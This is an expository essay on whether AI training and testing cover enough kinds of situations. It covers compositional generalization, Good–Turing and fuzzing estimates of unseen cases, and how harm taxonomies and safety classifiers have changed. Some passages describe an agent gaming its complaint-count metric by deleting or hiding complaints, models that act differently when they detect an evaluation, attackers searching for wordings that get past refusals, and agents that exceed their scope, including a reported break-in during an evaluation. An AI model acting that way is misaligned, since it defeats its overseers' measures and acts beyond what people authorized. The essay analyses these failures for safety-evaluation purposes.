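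Uselis and colleagues' finding that scale isn't enough for compositional generalization conflicts less than it seems to with Redhardt and colleagues' finding that scale can produce it, because the teams added different kinds of data. Redhardt's team added new combinations, while Uselis's team found that adding more images of the same combinations didn't help. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) reports the same pattern in models that generate images. With four shapes and eight colors, covering more of the 32 combinations helped more than adding images of each.

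Web data tends to lack many combinations of familiar elements. Uselis and colleagues point out that in LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images, plausible pairs such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" are rare or missing. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis*, say that a few combinations of skills are very common in language models' training data and most are rare. They arranged skills in a hierarchy, used it to pick the combinations that would add the most information, and generated training examples for those. Models trained on these examples followed complex instructions better than models trained on data from other generation methods, and did better on tests of agents.

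### Web tasks with eight familiar parts

*Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents* (2026) reports a test of web agents on pages that each combined three to eight familiar parts, such as a form or a menu, with 100 tasks for each number of parts. Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, completed 85% of the three-part tasks but only 19% of the eight-part ones. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, fell from 97% to 46%.

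Longer tasks offer more chances to make a mistake, so some decline is inevitable. If mistakes on each part were independent, a model that completes 85% of three-part tasks would get each part right with probability 0.85^(1/3), or about 0.947, and would complete about 65% of eight-part tasks. By the same calculation, GPT-4o-mini would complete about 92% of them. Both models did far worse, so putting the parts together made each part harder.

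This doesn't prove that the models failed because the combinations were new. A page with eight parts is also longer and more cluttered, and a model might do as badly on a familiar page of that length. The paper's method raised the eight-part results to 61% and 88%, so the models could do much of the work with help. Both models are much weaker than the strongest current ones, and the test measured competence at web tasks, not conduct.

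### Harmless parts and a harmful whole

The most worrying failures in how an AI behaves when it meets new combinations involve requests whose parts are all harmless. Someone might ask an assistant where a named colleague parks, when she usually leaves work, and which streets near the office are badly lit. Each question has ordinary uses, but together they can suggest, depending on who is asking, that someone is planning to follow her.

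An additive learner has trouble here however it learned the parts. If training taught it that each question is entirely harmless, the three together add nothing to its estimate of danger. If training taught it to treat each question as slightly suspicious, the sum could be high enough to make it refuse, but it would then also refuse a security manager who asks about parking, shift times and lighting to plan a patrol. To distinguish the dangerous request from the manager's, the model needs to detect whether the questions all concern one person, which is a relation between the parts, like a match between two languages.

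Training on examples of a combination could teach a system how the parts relate, if all the parts appear in one conversation. If each part appears in a separate conversation and the system keeps no memory, none of its inputs contains the combination, so no amount of training could teach it to respond. Detecting the combination would require examining the conversations together.

### The conditions a developer can check

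A developer can avoid most of the work of covering mixtures if the model can combine familiar elements, but only if the training data contains every element, includes enough connected mixtures of them, and is missing few of the interactions among them.

Developers have the most control over mixtures. A company with separate training sets for medical questions, role-play and agent work can deliberately combine them, much as one would add the pair 3–4 in Schug's example. Redhardt's results suggest it should also add examples of its rarest elements. It can then test the model on whole combinations held out of training instead of on randomly chosen conversations. A random sample would repeat the mistake of SCAN's first test, on which a network scored above 99% even though it couldn't use "jump" in a new command.

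Interactions between features are harder to check. Developers can use covering arrays, as software testers do, to put every small group of features into at least one test. If the model handles each feature correctly on its own but answers wrongly when they are combined, the test has revealed an interaction that training did not cover. This works only if the interactions that matter involve just a few features, as the software faults did.

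The condition that the training data contains every element is the hardest to verify, because a developer who lists the elements found in that data will miss any it lacks.

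## Estimating how many kinds have not been seen

A developer can't list the kinds of situation that the training data lacks, but can estimate how often they will come up. In the 1940s, Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on this problem while breaking German ciphers, and ecologists worked on it to find out how many species their traps had missed. The resulting methods give a numerical way to assess closure, the premise that the omitted kinds are rare enough, or harmless enough, to accept.

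### Closure as a number

Suppose that kind i makes up a share pᵢ of the situations a system will meet. The missing mass is the combined share of all the kinds that have not yet appeared:

U = Σ pᵢ over the unseen kinds.

This is the chance that the next case belongs to no known kind. If a mistake on kind i costs cᵢ, closure also depends on

C = Σ pᵢcᵢ over the unseen kinds,

which is the expected cost per case if the system gets every unseen kind wrong. Closure holds when C is small enough to accept. The system may get some unseen kinds right, because training on one kind can carry over to others, so C is a pessimistic figure.

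The unseen kinds that make up most of U can differ from those that make up most of C. Suppose a medical chatbot has never encountered a certain dialect, which one user in a thousand writes in, or a certain drug interaction, which comes up once in 10 million conversations. Each mistake with the dialect wastes a minute, while a mistake with the drug interaction kills someone. The dialect then makes up nearly all of U, and the drug interaction makes up nearly all of C.

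### Discovery curves that only look flat

A discovery curve plots the number of distinct kinds found against the number of cases examined. Someone who reads a company's chat logs will find a new kind in almost every conversation at first, then less and less often, so the curve flattens. A flatter curve does not necessarily mean that few kinds remain.

But the slope of the curve shows only how often new kinds are turning up. A flat stretch is evidence that U is small, but it doesn't show that few kinds are missing. Whether a curve looks flat also depends on how it is drawn. Suppose the reader finds another 100 kinds every time the number of conversations grows tenfold. Going from 1,000 conversations to 10,000 adds 100 kinds, and so does going from 1 million to 10 million. After 10 million, the next million conversations add only about four, so the curve looks level even though it never stops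 rising.

Software testers have seen this happen. In *Reachable Coverage*, Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) studied 11 fuzzers, programs that test other software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. They plotted how much code the fuzzers reached in 32 widely used programs during week-long runs. Such curves always seem to level off on an ordinary time axis, but only one of the 32 leveled off on an axis where each step multiplies the time by ten.

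### Kinds that appeared once

The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once, f₁, divided by the number of cases, n:

U ≈ f₁/n.

If reviewers sort 10,000 conversations by kind and 30 kinds appear only once, the estimated share of new conversations that belong to unseen kinds is 30/10,000, or 0.3%. At that rate, a service with a million conversations a day would get about 3,000 a day of kinds the reviewers had never seen.

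This works because each of the 10,000 conversations can be treated as the next case and compared with the other 9,999. Its kind is missing from the others only if that kind appeared once in the whole set. This is true of 30 conversations, so 0.3% of them are new when treated this way.

The estimate can be far off. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee, due to McAllester and Ortiz, that holds however many kinds there are and however common each is. With probability 1 − γ, the error is at most

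1/n + 2.42·√(ln(4/γ)/n).

With 10,000 cases and 95% confidence, the worst-case error is about 5 percentage points, 17 times the estimate itself. Typical errors are much smaller, but a developer who wanted to guarantee an error within 0.1 points would need about 26 million cases.

The same reasoning gives an estimate of C, found by adding up the harm a mistake would do in each kind that appeared once and dividing by n. If a mistake would do 1 unit of harm in 29 of the 30 kinds and 1,000 units in the last, the estimate is 1,029/10,000, or about 0.1 units per case. This method is right on average, but nearly all of the estimate comes from one kind. The drug interaction that comes up once in 10 million conversations has about a 0.1% chance of appearing in a sample of 10,000, so almost every sample would miss it and give an estimate that is much too low.

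### Cutting the kinds finer

The estimate also depends on how the reviewers divide conversations into kinds. The table shows an invented example in which they sort the same 10,000 conversations in four ways.

| Two conversations are the same kind if they share | Kinds that appeared once | Estimated missing mass | New cases a day, at a million a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A topic | 2 | 0.02% | 200 |
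| A topic and what the user wants done | 30 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| Those, the person affected and the tools available | 900 | 9% | 90,000 |
| Their exact wording | 9,800 | 98% | 980,000 |

Splitting kinds into smaller ones never lowers the estimate. A kind that appeared once still yields one kind that appeared once, and splitting a more common kind can add others. Overly fine splitting affected *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which uses Good–Turing to estimate how much its samples of model output have missed. Its grouping method left paraphrases as separate items, which inflated the number that appeared once, so the paper treats its estimates as upper limits.

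Sorting too coarsely is more dangerous, because it hides new kinds. Reviewers who sort by topic would group a question about the safe dose of a painkiller with a message from someone who has already taken the whole bottle. Even if they had never seen a message like that before, they wouldn't count it as new. A low estimate of unseen kinds is therefore reassuring only if the situations within each kind call for the same response. Reviewers who define kinds narrowly enough to ensure this will have too few examples of each, as will a developer choosing cells for Xu and Mannor's guarantee.

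### Three over p

A developer can count failures instead of sorting cases into kinds. If a system fails on a share p of cases, its chance of handling n independent cases without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance drops below 5% once n reaches about 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. So after 3/p trials without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

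Ten thousand conversations without a failure put the rate below 0.03%, which still allows up to 300 failures a day at a million conversations a day. Getting the limit down to one in a million takes 3 million conversations without a failure, and someone has to check every answer. If one fails, the number needed rises to about 4.7 million. If the developer fixes the fault, the count starts again with new conversations, because the system has changed.

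The rule of three covers failures on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of cases, and it doesn't depend on how people divide cases into kinds. It can show that failures are rare among cases like those tested, but not that they are impossible.

### Software testing as a search for species

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the ecologists' methods to fuzzing. Each input the fuzzer generates corresponds to one animal an ecologist catches. The input's species is the path the program takes through its code, together with whether the program crashes, so a first crash on a familiar path counts as a new species. The chance of finding a new species is therefore an upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals a new kind of crash. Reviewers of an AI system could likewise record both the kind of situation and whether the response was acceptable, so that the first bad answer to a familiar kind of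 question would count as a new species.

Böhme ran a fuzzer for a week on libjpeg-turbo, an image library that many browsers use.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs generated | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths that one input had taken | 447 | 95 |
| Paths that two inputs had taken | 70 | 42 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
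| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |

Judged by the last row, the fuzzer seemed further from finished after 24 hours than after 12. That figure fluctuated by up to four orders of magnitude, while the Good–Turing estimate changed smoothly. Böhme's explanation is that the rare species a tester has already found provide almost all the information about the species not yet found.

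Estimating how many species remain unseen is harder. A common method, developed by Anne Chao, puts their number at about f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of species seen exactly once and exactly twice. After 12 hours, this gives 447²/(2 × 70), or about 1,430 unseen paths. Added to the 4,944 already found, that makes about 6,370 in total. By 24 hours, the estimated total had fallen to about 5,200. By the end of the week the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths and seemed nearly finished, so the first estimate was probably too high and the second was certainly too low.

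Very different numbers of kinds can make up the same missing mass. A missing mass of 0.3% could consist of 30 kinds that each occur once in 10,000 cases, or of 3 million kinds that each occur once in a billion. The number of kinds that appeared twice helps distinguish these possibilities, since the first would produce about 15 such kinds and the second almost none. But a mixture of the two would look much like the first. According to Liyanage and colleagues, Chao therefore argued that estimating the total is unreasonable, and proposed her formula as a lower limit.

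They tested seven such estimators on fuzzing. On five small programs whose reachable code they could establish, all but one of the estimators came within 15% on average after an initial period, and they improved with longer runs. On six larger programs, all seven predicted totals that the fuzzer later passed. After a day of fuzzing ffmpeg, a video-processing program, the fuzzer had reached 15,296 blocks of code on average, and the estimates of the total ranged from 15,362 to 17,237. After a week, it had reached 22,555. After three hours on jsoncpp, all seven estimators indicated that nothing was left to find, but the fuzzer then found 29 more blocks.

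Later work doesn't agree on whether the estimates are too high or too low. *Better Distributional Fit Does Not Improve Reachable Coverage Estimation in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing estimators are often too high. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan to test 12 estimators on artificial programs built to have a known total.

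Judging closure requires only the missing mass, which is easier to estimate than the number of kinds. Fewness depends on that number, so treating a flat discovery curve as evidence of fewness relies on the weaker method.

Böhme points out that even the estimate of the missing mass applies only to inputs the fuzzer could generate from its starting files. Similarly, a sample of last month's conversations can't show how often new kinds will arise once a new group of people starts using the system.

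### Drawing requirements instead of situations

In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) sample the requirements that developers have for a system, instead of the situations it meets. Their framework, Aligned-PAC learning, is named after "probably approximately correct" learning, the standard theory of how many examples a learner needs. Each requirement consists of a source of examples, a loss between 0 and 1 that measures how badly the system does on each example, and the highest acceptable average loss.

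For a self-driving car, one requirement might be to drive much as people do on ordinary roads, and another might be to avoid collisions when there is a hazard. A car that already meets the first requirement gets no credit for exceeding it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua designed the framework this way because, when a car is trained on a single average, small improvements on wide, empty roads can outweigh a terrible response to a rare hazard.

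They assume that requirements come from a distribution, much as conversations come from a population of users. The developer trains on some requirements and wants to know whether success carries over to the rest. To measure this, they give the system a score on each requirement, which is zero if its average loss is within the limit and otherwise the square of the excess. The misalignment gap is the average score over the whole distribution minus the average score over the training requirements. A large gap means that the system does worse across the distribution than its training results suggest. A small gap is reassuring only if the system also does well on its training requirements.

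Their Theorem 1 shows how much testing is enough to estimate the gap to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The tester draws N requirements and k examples of each, where

N = 8 ln(4/δ)/ε² and k = 1/ε,

both rounded up. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, N is 3,506 and k is 10. The tester does this once with fresh requirements and once with requirements drawn from the training set, which takes 3,506 × 10 × 2 = 70,120 examples. Each of the two averages may then be off by 0.05. Half of that allowance covers the luck of which requirements were drawn, and half covers the error from judging each one on only ten examples.

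With ε = 0.1, this test might not distinguish a perfect system from one that exceeded the limit on every requirement by 0.3, because the second system's average score would be only 0.09. Under the theorem, ε = 0.01 requires about 350,000 fresh requirements and 70 million examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give a method that needs far fewer examples, but they prove that in the worst case every method needs a number of fresh requirements at least proportional to 1/ε².

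A developer who only wants to know that serious violations are uncommon needs much less testing. Their Theorem 4 works like the rule of three. If a system passes on all of 600 fresh requirements, with 35 examples of each, the developer can be 95% confident that it exceeds the limit by more than 0.1 on at most 1% of requirements. With ε as that 1%, the theorem requires 6/ε requirements instead of 3/ε because a test of 35 examples may miss such a violation half the time.

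The framework partly solves the problem of rare but dangerous kinds, since the developer can give hazards a large share of the requirements however seldom they occur on the road. But a hazard that nobody has thought of gets no share. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say that all their guarantees are relative to the chosen distribution, and that choosing requirements that faithfully capture people's intentions remains an open problem. They also don't settle how many requirements a system must train on before it succeeds on new ones.

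They suggest that an AI agent could write the requirements, but warn that it might share blind spots with the system it is testing. Good–Turing could estimate how often the agent would produce a new requirement, but it wouldn't reveal those blind spots because it can't identify the requirements the agent would never produce.

### Cases that someone is looking for

All these estimates assume that later cases are drawn independently from the same source as the tested ones. People trying to make a system misbehave break that assumption. Suppose one in 100,000 wordings of a request for a forged prescription gets past a chatbot's refusals. Ordinary users will almost never find one, but by the rule of three, someone whose program tries 300,000 independent wordings has about a 95% chance of finding one and can then publish it.

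An AI system can also search for gaps itself. When developers forbid one of an optimizing system's harmful plans, it may adopt the most similar plan they haven't forbidden, a problem Yudkowsky calls the "nearest unblocked strategy". For example, an agent whose job is to reduce the number of open complaints might start deleting them. If its developers forbid deletion, it might mark complaints as duplicates, and if they forbid that, it might move them to a folder that nobody counts. These situations might make up only a billionth of the cases in any sample of ordinary work, but the agent would still end up in them because it chooses whatever scores best.

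Fuzzing provides some evidence that search can badly distort the estimates. Many modern fuzzers keep the inputs that reached new code and try variations on them, so their chance of finding a particular error rises during the run. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators that ignore this substantially underestimate the remaining risk. Bringing the risk down to the estimated level might require running the fuzzer for orders of magnitude longer.

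One reply is that statisticians can correct for the distortion the search causes, and the same paper proposes new estimators that do so. In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work showing that the distortion shrinks as a run continues. They plan to test whether the estimates become reliable late in a run, but acknowledge that the distortion might stop shrinking or grow again. Unlike a fuzzer, which has a fixed method of searching, a determined person can also invent a new one.

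Developers can also count searches instead of inputs. If 300 people, chosen at random from those likely to attack a chatbot, each spend a day attacking it and none succeeds, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such attackers would succeed in a day. Recording only the successful attacks wouldn't give this figure because, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out, finding an input that causes a failure doesn't establish how often the failure happens. The method works less well when an AI system does the searching, because 300 copies of one model aren't independent. If one copy finds a way around a rule, the others are likely to find it too.

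Another reply is that a well-trained system won't look for gaps. Anthropic reduced misconduct with advice data, which gives this some support. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue that testing on unseen requirements can expose a system that has merely exploited the requirements it trained on. Their guarantees hold only if the developer draws the test requirements after training is finished, and draws new ones after any change made in response to the results. The system must also behave the same way in tests as in use, which is doubtful for a model that can tell when someone is evaluating it.

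A developer can also make closure easier to satisfy by reducing the harm mistakes cause instead of making mistakes less likely. An agent that can read customer records but has no means of changing them can't destroy them, even if it misunderstands an instruction or finds a loophole in one. This restriction protects the records in situations nobody has listed, but it also prevents the agent from doing useful work that requires changing them.

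## Lists of harms and how they have grown

Developers also record the kinds of situation they know about in harm taxonomies, which list kinds of harmful content or conduct, usually with a definition of each. Companies, governments and standards bodies have published many of these lists and often revise them, so we can compare an old list with a newer one to see what was added. It is evidence for closure if most additions only refine earlier categories, and evidence against it if most are harms that nobody had provided for.

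Testers use a taxonomy to decide which prompts to write, and labelers use it to judge a model's answers consistently. It also defines the task of a safety classifier, a separate model that sorts requests or answers into allowed and disallowed.

### From a written category to a threshold

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta built its first safety classifier for chatbots. Meta began with six categories of harm and wrote a guideline for each that separated acceptable text from unsafe text. In the category of guns and illegal weapons, for example, a statement is unsafe if it could help someone make or acquire a weapon illegally.

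To get examples, they took opening messages from a harmlessness dataset that Anthropic had published and had a Llama model reply to each, sometimes helping and sometimes refusing. Meta's red team, which looks for ways to make models misbehave, then labeled every message and reply as safe or unsafe and gave each a category. This produced 13,997 labeled pairs, three-quarters of them for training. The categories were very uneven in size, with 3,915 messages about criminal planning and only 89 about suicide and self-harm.

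Fine-tuning on these pairs taught a model with 7 billion weights to read the list of categories and a conversation, then answer "safe" or "unsafe" and name any categories violated. The classifier's score is the probability it gives to "unsafe" as its first word. The operator picks a threshold and blocks anything that scores above it. A homework service for children might choose 0.2, while a writing tool for crime novelists might choose 0.8. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a platform that lets operators change the threshold and the active categories with every request.

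No threshold eliminates both kinds of error. According to *Llama Guard 4 12B*, a copy of Meta's model card on the AI model-hosting site Hugging Face, a later version caught 69% of unsafe English responses and wrongly flagged 11% of safe ones. If 100 of every 10,000 responses are unsafe, that classifier catches 69 of them and flags 1,089 harmless ones, so about 94% of its alarms are false. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more unsafe responses.

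Inan and colleagues also trained the classifier to follow whatever list it receives. In some unsafe examples, they deleted the violated categories from the list and changed the label to "safe". This helps developers whose rules differ from Meta's. But "safe" then means only "not on this list", so the classifier should label a request for an illegal gun as safe if no listed category covers weapons.

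### Counting the categories

The table below gives the number of categories in eight lists. Inan and colleagues give the count for OpenAI's moderation service, which screens text for harmful content. The counts for Meta's later classifiers come from their model cards, including those for *Llama Guard 3 8B* and *Llama Guard 3 1B*. AILuminate is a safety benchmark from MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops standard tests for AI. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) introduced its first full version. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) compiled its list by hand from 8 government policies and 16 company policies. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a classifier for text and images.

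| List | Year | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 2023 | 11 |
| Llama Guard | 2023 | 6 |
| AIR 2024 | 2024 | 314, in 45 groups |
| Llama Guard 3, larger text version | 2024 | 14 |
| Llama Guard 3, smaller text version | 2024 | 13 |
| AILuminate 1.0 | 2025 | 12 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 2025 | 14 |
| SingGuard | 2026 | more than 80, in 27 groups |

These counts are a poor measure of how much each list covers, because some lists divide harms more finely than others. OpenAI's 11 categories covered only five subjects: hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content and violence. Llama Guard's six categories included weapons, drugs and criminal planning, which OpenAI's list lacked, but had no specific guidance on harassment or on sexual content involving minors.

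AIR 2024 gets 132 of its 314 categories by combining shorter lists, so the total is weaker evidence against there being only a few kinds than it seems. It pairs every discriminatory activity with each of 20 protected characteristics, such as race and disability, to get 60 categories of discrimination. That implies three activities, so a model that handled the activities and characteristics separately would have 23 things to learn instead of 60. The 72 privacy categories combine activities with types of sensitive data in a similar way.

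Lists can also shrink. MLCommons's list had 13 hazards when Meta trained the smaller Llama Guard 3, but its AILuminate benchmark has 12 because it treats elections as part of specialized advice. OpenAI's 2024 usage policy dropped categories for depictions of violence and for military uses that AIR 2024 found in the 2023 policy.

The largest collection is the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI Risk Repository. Its *Repository Update* (2025) reports growth from about 770 categories in 43 documents in August 2024 to over 1,700 in December 2025. The first release averaged 18 categories per document, and the nine documents added in December 2025 averaged about 22. These figures don't show how many new harms are being found, because the repository extracts the risks each document lists, including familiar ones. One of the nine new documents, for example, is a survey that covers privacy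 leaks, false statements and toxic language. The repository sorts its entries into 24 subdomains, and the number of subdomains added over time would be better evidence of whether new kinds of harm are still appearing.

### Self-harm in six lists

Nearly every list includes self-harm, but the definitions differ in what they prohibit.

| List | Where self-harm appears | What the list treats as a violation |
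|---|---|---|
| Perspective, a tool for moderating online comments | Nowhere | Nothing specific |
| Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety | One of four categories | Content rated for severity on a scale from 0 to 6 |
| OpenAI's moderation service (2023) | Three categories | Self-harm in general, intent to self-harm, and instructions |
| Llama Guard (2023) | One of six | Encouraging, condoning or enabling it, or answering a person who expresses intent without linking to health resources |
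| AIR 2024 | A heading under content safety | Several specific risks taken from policies |
| AILuminate 1.0 | One of twelve | Enabling, encouraging or endorsing intentional self-harm, including disordered eating |

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she wants to cut herself, and it replies kindly, asks what happened and offers to keep talking. Under Llama Guard's guideline, the reply is unsafe because it has no link to health resources, which the guideline explicitly requires even in entirely supportive replies. Under AILuminate, the reply is acceptable because it doesn't enable, encourage or endorse self-harm. OpenAI's category for intent suggests that its classifier would flag the woman's own message, but a flag doesn't determine whether to show her a crisis line, delete the message or do something else.

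Two Meta documents also differ on self-harm. *Model Cards & Prompt formats* prohibits content that "excuses" it, while the model card for Llama Guard 4 prohibits responses that "endorse" it. A reply that calls starving before an audition understandable might excuse disordered eating without endorsing it.

These lists share a heading but describe different kinds of situations, so two developers can both report that their training covers self-harm even though they have taught their models different things.

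### A test for new kinds

To find out whether an addition to a list is new, we can ask whether a careful reader of the old list would have known where to put the case. The reader gets only the old list and its definitions, and has to say which category the case belongs to and whether the list allows it. The result sorts additions as follows:

- In a split, the reader finds a category and reaches the same verdict as the new list, which only divides the category more finely.
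- In a redrawn boundary, the reader finds a category, but the new list gives a different verdict.
- In a new kind, the reader finds no category, or can't choose one without making up a rule.

Llama Guard's original list put most crimes under "violence and hate" or "criminal planning". Later versions split crimes into violent and non-violent, but a reader could easily have placed an assault or a burglary in the original list.

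Moving elections under specialized advice changed which responses count as violations. Meta's elections category prohibits false information about when, where and how to vote. AILuminate instead prohibits electoral advice without a disclaimer, and it tells the people who label responses not to judge accuracy. If a chatbot gives the correct closing time of a polling station without a disclaimer, the response is acceptable under Meta's category but a violation in AILuminate. The reverse is true if it gives the wrong time but suggests checking with the election office.

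The test finds harms that are new to a list, but they may be old problems. The first Llama Guard list had no category for defamation, which has long had its own body of law. Inan and colleagues had offered their list as a sample, so leaving defamation out was not a failure to foresee it.

Whether a harm counts as a new kind also depends on how broad the old categories are. A category for "miscellaneous" crimes can include anything that a legislature later makes illegal, so a reader would rarely find a new kind. Sorting conversations too coarsely is the same mistake. Hindsight is also a problem, because someone who knows the new category will easily see hints of it in the old text. To avoid this, researchers could give the case to several readers who have never seen the new list, and count it as a new kind if they disagree about where it belongs in the old one.

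### Reliance, intimate imagery and agents

Emotional reliance means depending on a chatbot for comfort so much that it harms the rest of a person's life. Suppose a widower talks to one every night for a year and gradually stops answering his daughter's calls. Every reply he gets is kind, and none encourages self-harm or breaks any other AILuminate rule. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark judges one prompt and one response at a time, so it leaves out the cumulative effects of repeated interactions. Adding a thirteenth category wouldn't solve this, because no single response contains the harm.

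AIR 2024 covers part of the problem, since its manipulation heading would include a chatbot that makes a user feel guilty for logging off. But nobody manipulated the widower, so his case needs a new category in both lists.

The European Union's ban on AI-generated intimate imagery takes effect on 2 December 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Under the ban, a user might upload a photograph of a colleague and ask for a nude version. AILuminate covers only text, but the request clearly fits its category of sex-related crimes, which includes sharing intimate content without consent. AIR 2024 already had a category for non-consensual nudity, although only one of the nine developers whose policies it covered had named it: Stability AI, which makes image generators. The ban therefore changes the boundary of an existing category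 by turning one developer's rule into a legal prohibition. The rule will still be hard for a classifier to apply, since a photograph doesn't show whether the person in it consented.

Agents that exceed their authorized scope are a harder case. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation had broken into Hugging Face the month before. Several lists already included hacking, but as something a chatbot might help a person do. AILuminate, for example, counts a response as a violation if it enables, encourages or endorses cybercrime. A reader would recognize the harm but find no rule about an AI system that does the hacking itself.

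Milder cases involve no crime. For example, a user might ask an agent to draft an email to a client, and the agent might also send it. Another user might have wanted it sent, so whether sending it is acceptable depends on what this user authorized. AILuminate's twelve categories don't take authorization into account. An agent exceeding its scope is a new kind of harm for lists written with chatbots in mind.

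Some lists came closer to covering an AI's own actions. Meta's category of code interpreter abuse covers attempts to escape from the isolated environment where a program runs. AIR 2024 has a category for the unsafe operation of autonomous systems, which appeared in the government policies of the EU, the US and China but in only 6 of 13 sets of company policies. Those company policies mostly set out what customers may do with a model, so the customer would be the one breaking the rule. By June 2026, agent safety was one of SingGuard's eight main headings.

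### Unfamiliar categories

If a classifier handled unfamiliar categories well, gaps in a list would matter less. Inan and colleagues provide some evidence on this by testing OpenAI's moderation service on their own six categories. The scores below are for users' messages, and a classifier scores 1 if it ranks every unsafe message above every safe one. Random guessing would score about the share of messages in the test that are unsafe, which the second column estimates from the size of each category.

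| Category | Guessing | OpenAI's service | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guns and illegal weapons | 0.02 | 0.035 | 0.798 |
| Regulated substances | 0.07 | 0.085 | 0.944 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.01 | 0.417 | 0.842 |
| Violence and hate | 0.19 | 0.666 | 0.857 |

OpenAI's service did hardly better than guessing on weapons and drugs, which its list lacked, but far better than guessing on self-harm, violence and hate, which its list included. This suggests that a classifier learns very little about drugs from learning to detect threats and abuse. Llama Guard scored much higher, but the comparison isn't fair because it had trained on examples from the same collection.

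Classifiers transferred better between lists that overlapped. On OpenAI's own test set, Llama Guard scored 0.837 with its original categories, 0.847 when given OpenAI's categories instead, and 0.872 when also given two to four examples of each. OpenAI's service scored 0.856. These scores measure only how well the classifiers separated safe from unsafe messages, and Llama Guard was worse at naming the right category. The harm detectors built from models' activations had similar trouble with unfamiliar categories.

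Coverage can be uneven within a list too. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested classifiers on categories drawn from online platforms' official policies. It measured F1, a score that is high only if a classifier catches most unsafe content and most of what it flags is unsafe. The standard deviation of F1 across categories was generally above 10 points, which the paper attributes to developers giving some risks too little attention.

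### Policies supplied at run time

Some newer classifiers take a written policy as input along with each case, so an operator can add a rule without collecting examples or retraining. Llama Guard could already do this to some extent. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two open models that reason about a developer's policy before classifying a case.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports how well the two models applied several policies at once. A model got credit for a text only if its verdict was right under every policy.

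| Model | Right under every policy |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal safety model | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% |
| Larger model without the extra training | 32.5% |

The scoring is strict because the model must be right on every policy at once. If the test used ten policies and errors were independent, a score of 46.3% would mean the larger model was right on each policy about 92.6% of the time, or about 86% with five policies. On a 2022 test set that covered familiar subjects, the larger model's F1 was 82.9%, 2.5 points above the version without the extra training. The gain was 13.8 points when the model had to apply several policies at once.

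OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labeled examples can still outperform these models. A written rule is therefore only a partial substitute for examples. OpenAI doesn't say in the report whether any of the test policies resembled those in training, so we can't tell from the scores how the models would do with an unfamiliar rule.

Papers on later systems report higher accuracy on other tests. *AdaGuard* (2026) judges an agent's recorded behavior against a numbered list of rules that the user writes. The numbers have no fixed meaning, so the model can't succeed by remembering that rule 3 is about violence. Its version with 4 billion weights was 89.30% accurate on one benchmark and 71.82% on another, so accuracy on one benchmark is a poor guide to its accuracy on a new policy.

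*Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) arranges policies on subjects such as privacy and cybersecurity in a tree. Its model first finds the branch that applies, then judges the case by the policies there. It chose the right branch 93.10% of the time and judged safety correctly in 93.72% of 7,033 cases, with an average delay of 58 milliseconds. An operator can edit the tree, but the model can only apply policies that someone has written. If the widower's conversations match no branch, the model has no policy to judge them by, even if it chooses branches perfectly.

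### A stable core or a late list

One reading of this history is that the lists keep a stable core of harms while adding others. AIR 2024 found four categories, including harassment and privacy violations, in all 13 sets of company policies, and three more in all but one. MLCommons has extended AILuminate to French and Chinese, and to attempts to bypass models' safeguards, but still uses twelve hazard categories. If so, a developer who covers the core has covered most of the harm.

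The agreement among these lists is weaker evidence than it looks, because Meta based the Llama Guard 3 and 4 lists on the MLCommons list and did not arrive at the same kinds independently. The categories are also stable partly because they are broad. "Non-violent crimes" can keep its name while new frauds appear under it every year, and a model may need to learn something about each of them.

Lists of harms don't always trail events. AIR 2024 named non-consensual nudity two years before the EU's ban takes effect, and it named the unsafe operation of autonomous systems before the Hugging Face break-in. Someone had foreseen these harms, but most companies had not adopted the categories. Emotional reliance is a better example of a list trailing events, at least for AILuminate, whose format couldn't have detected it.

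The additions also tend to come when products gain new abilities, rather than gradually. Meta added code interpreter abuse for models that can run code, a maker of image generators listed non-consensual nudity, and agent safety became a main heading once companies were deploying agents. A list can therefore look complete for years while people use AI systems in the same way, then miss a whole class of cases after a product update.

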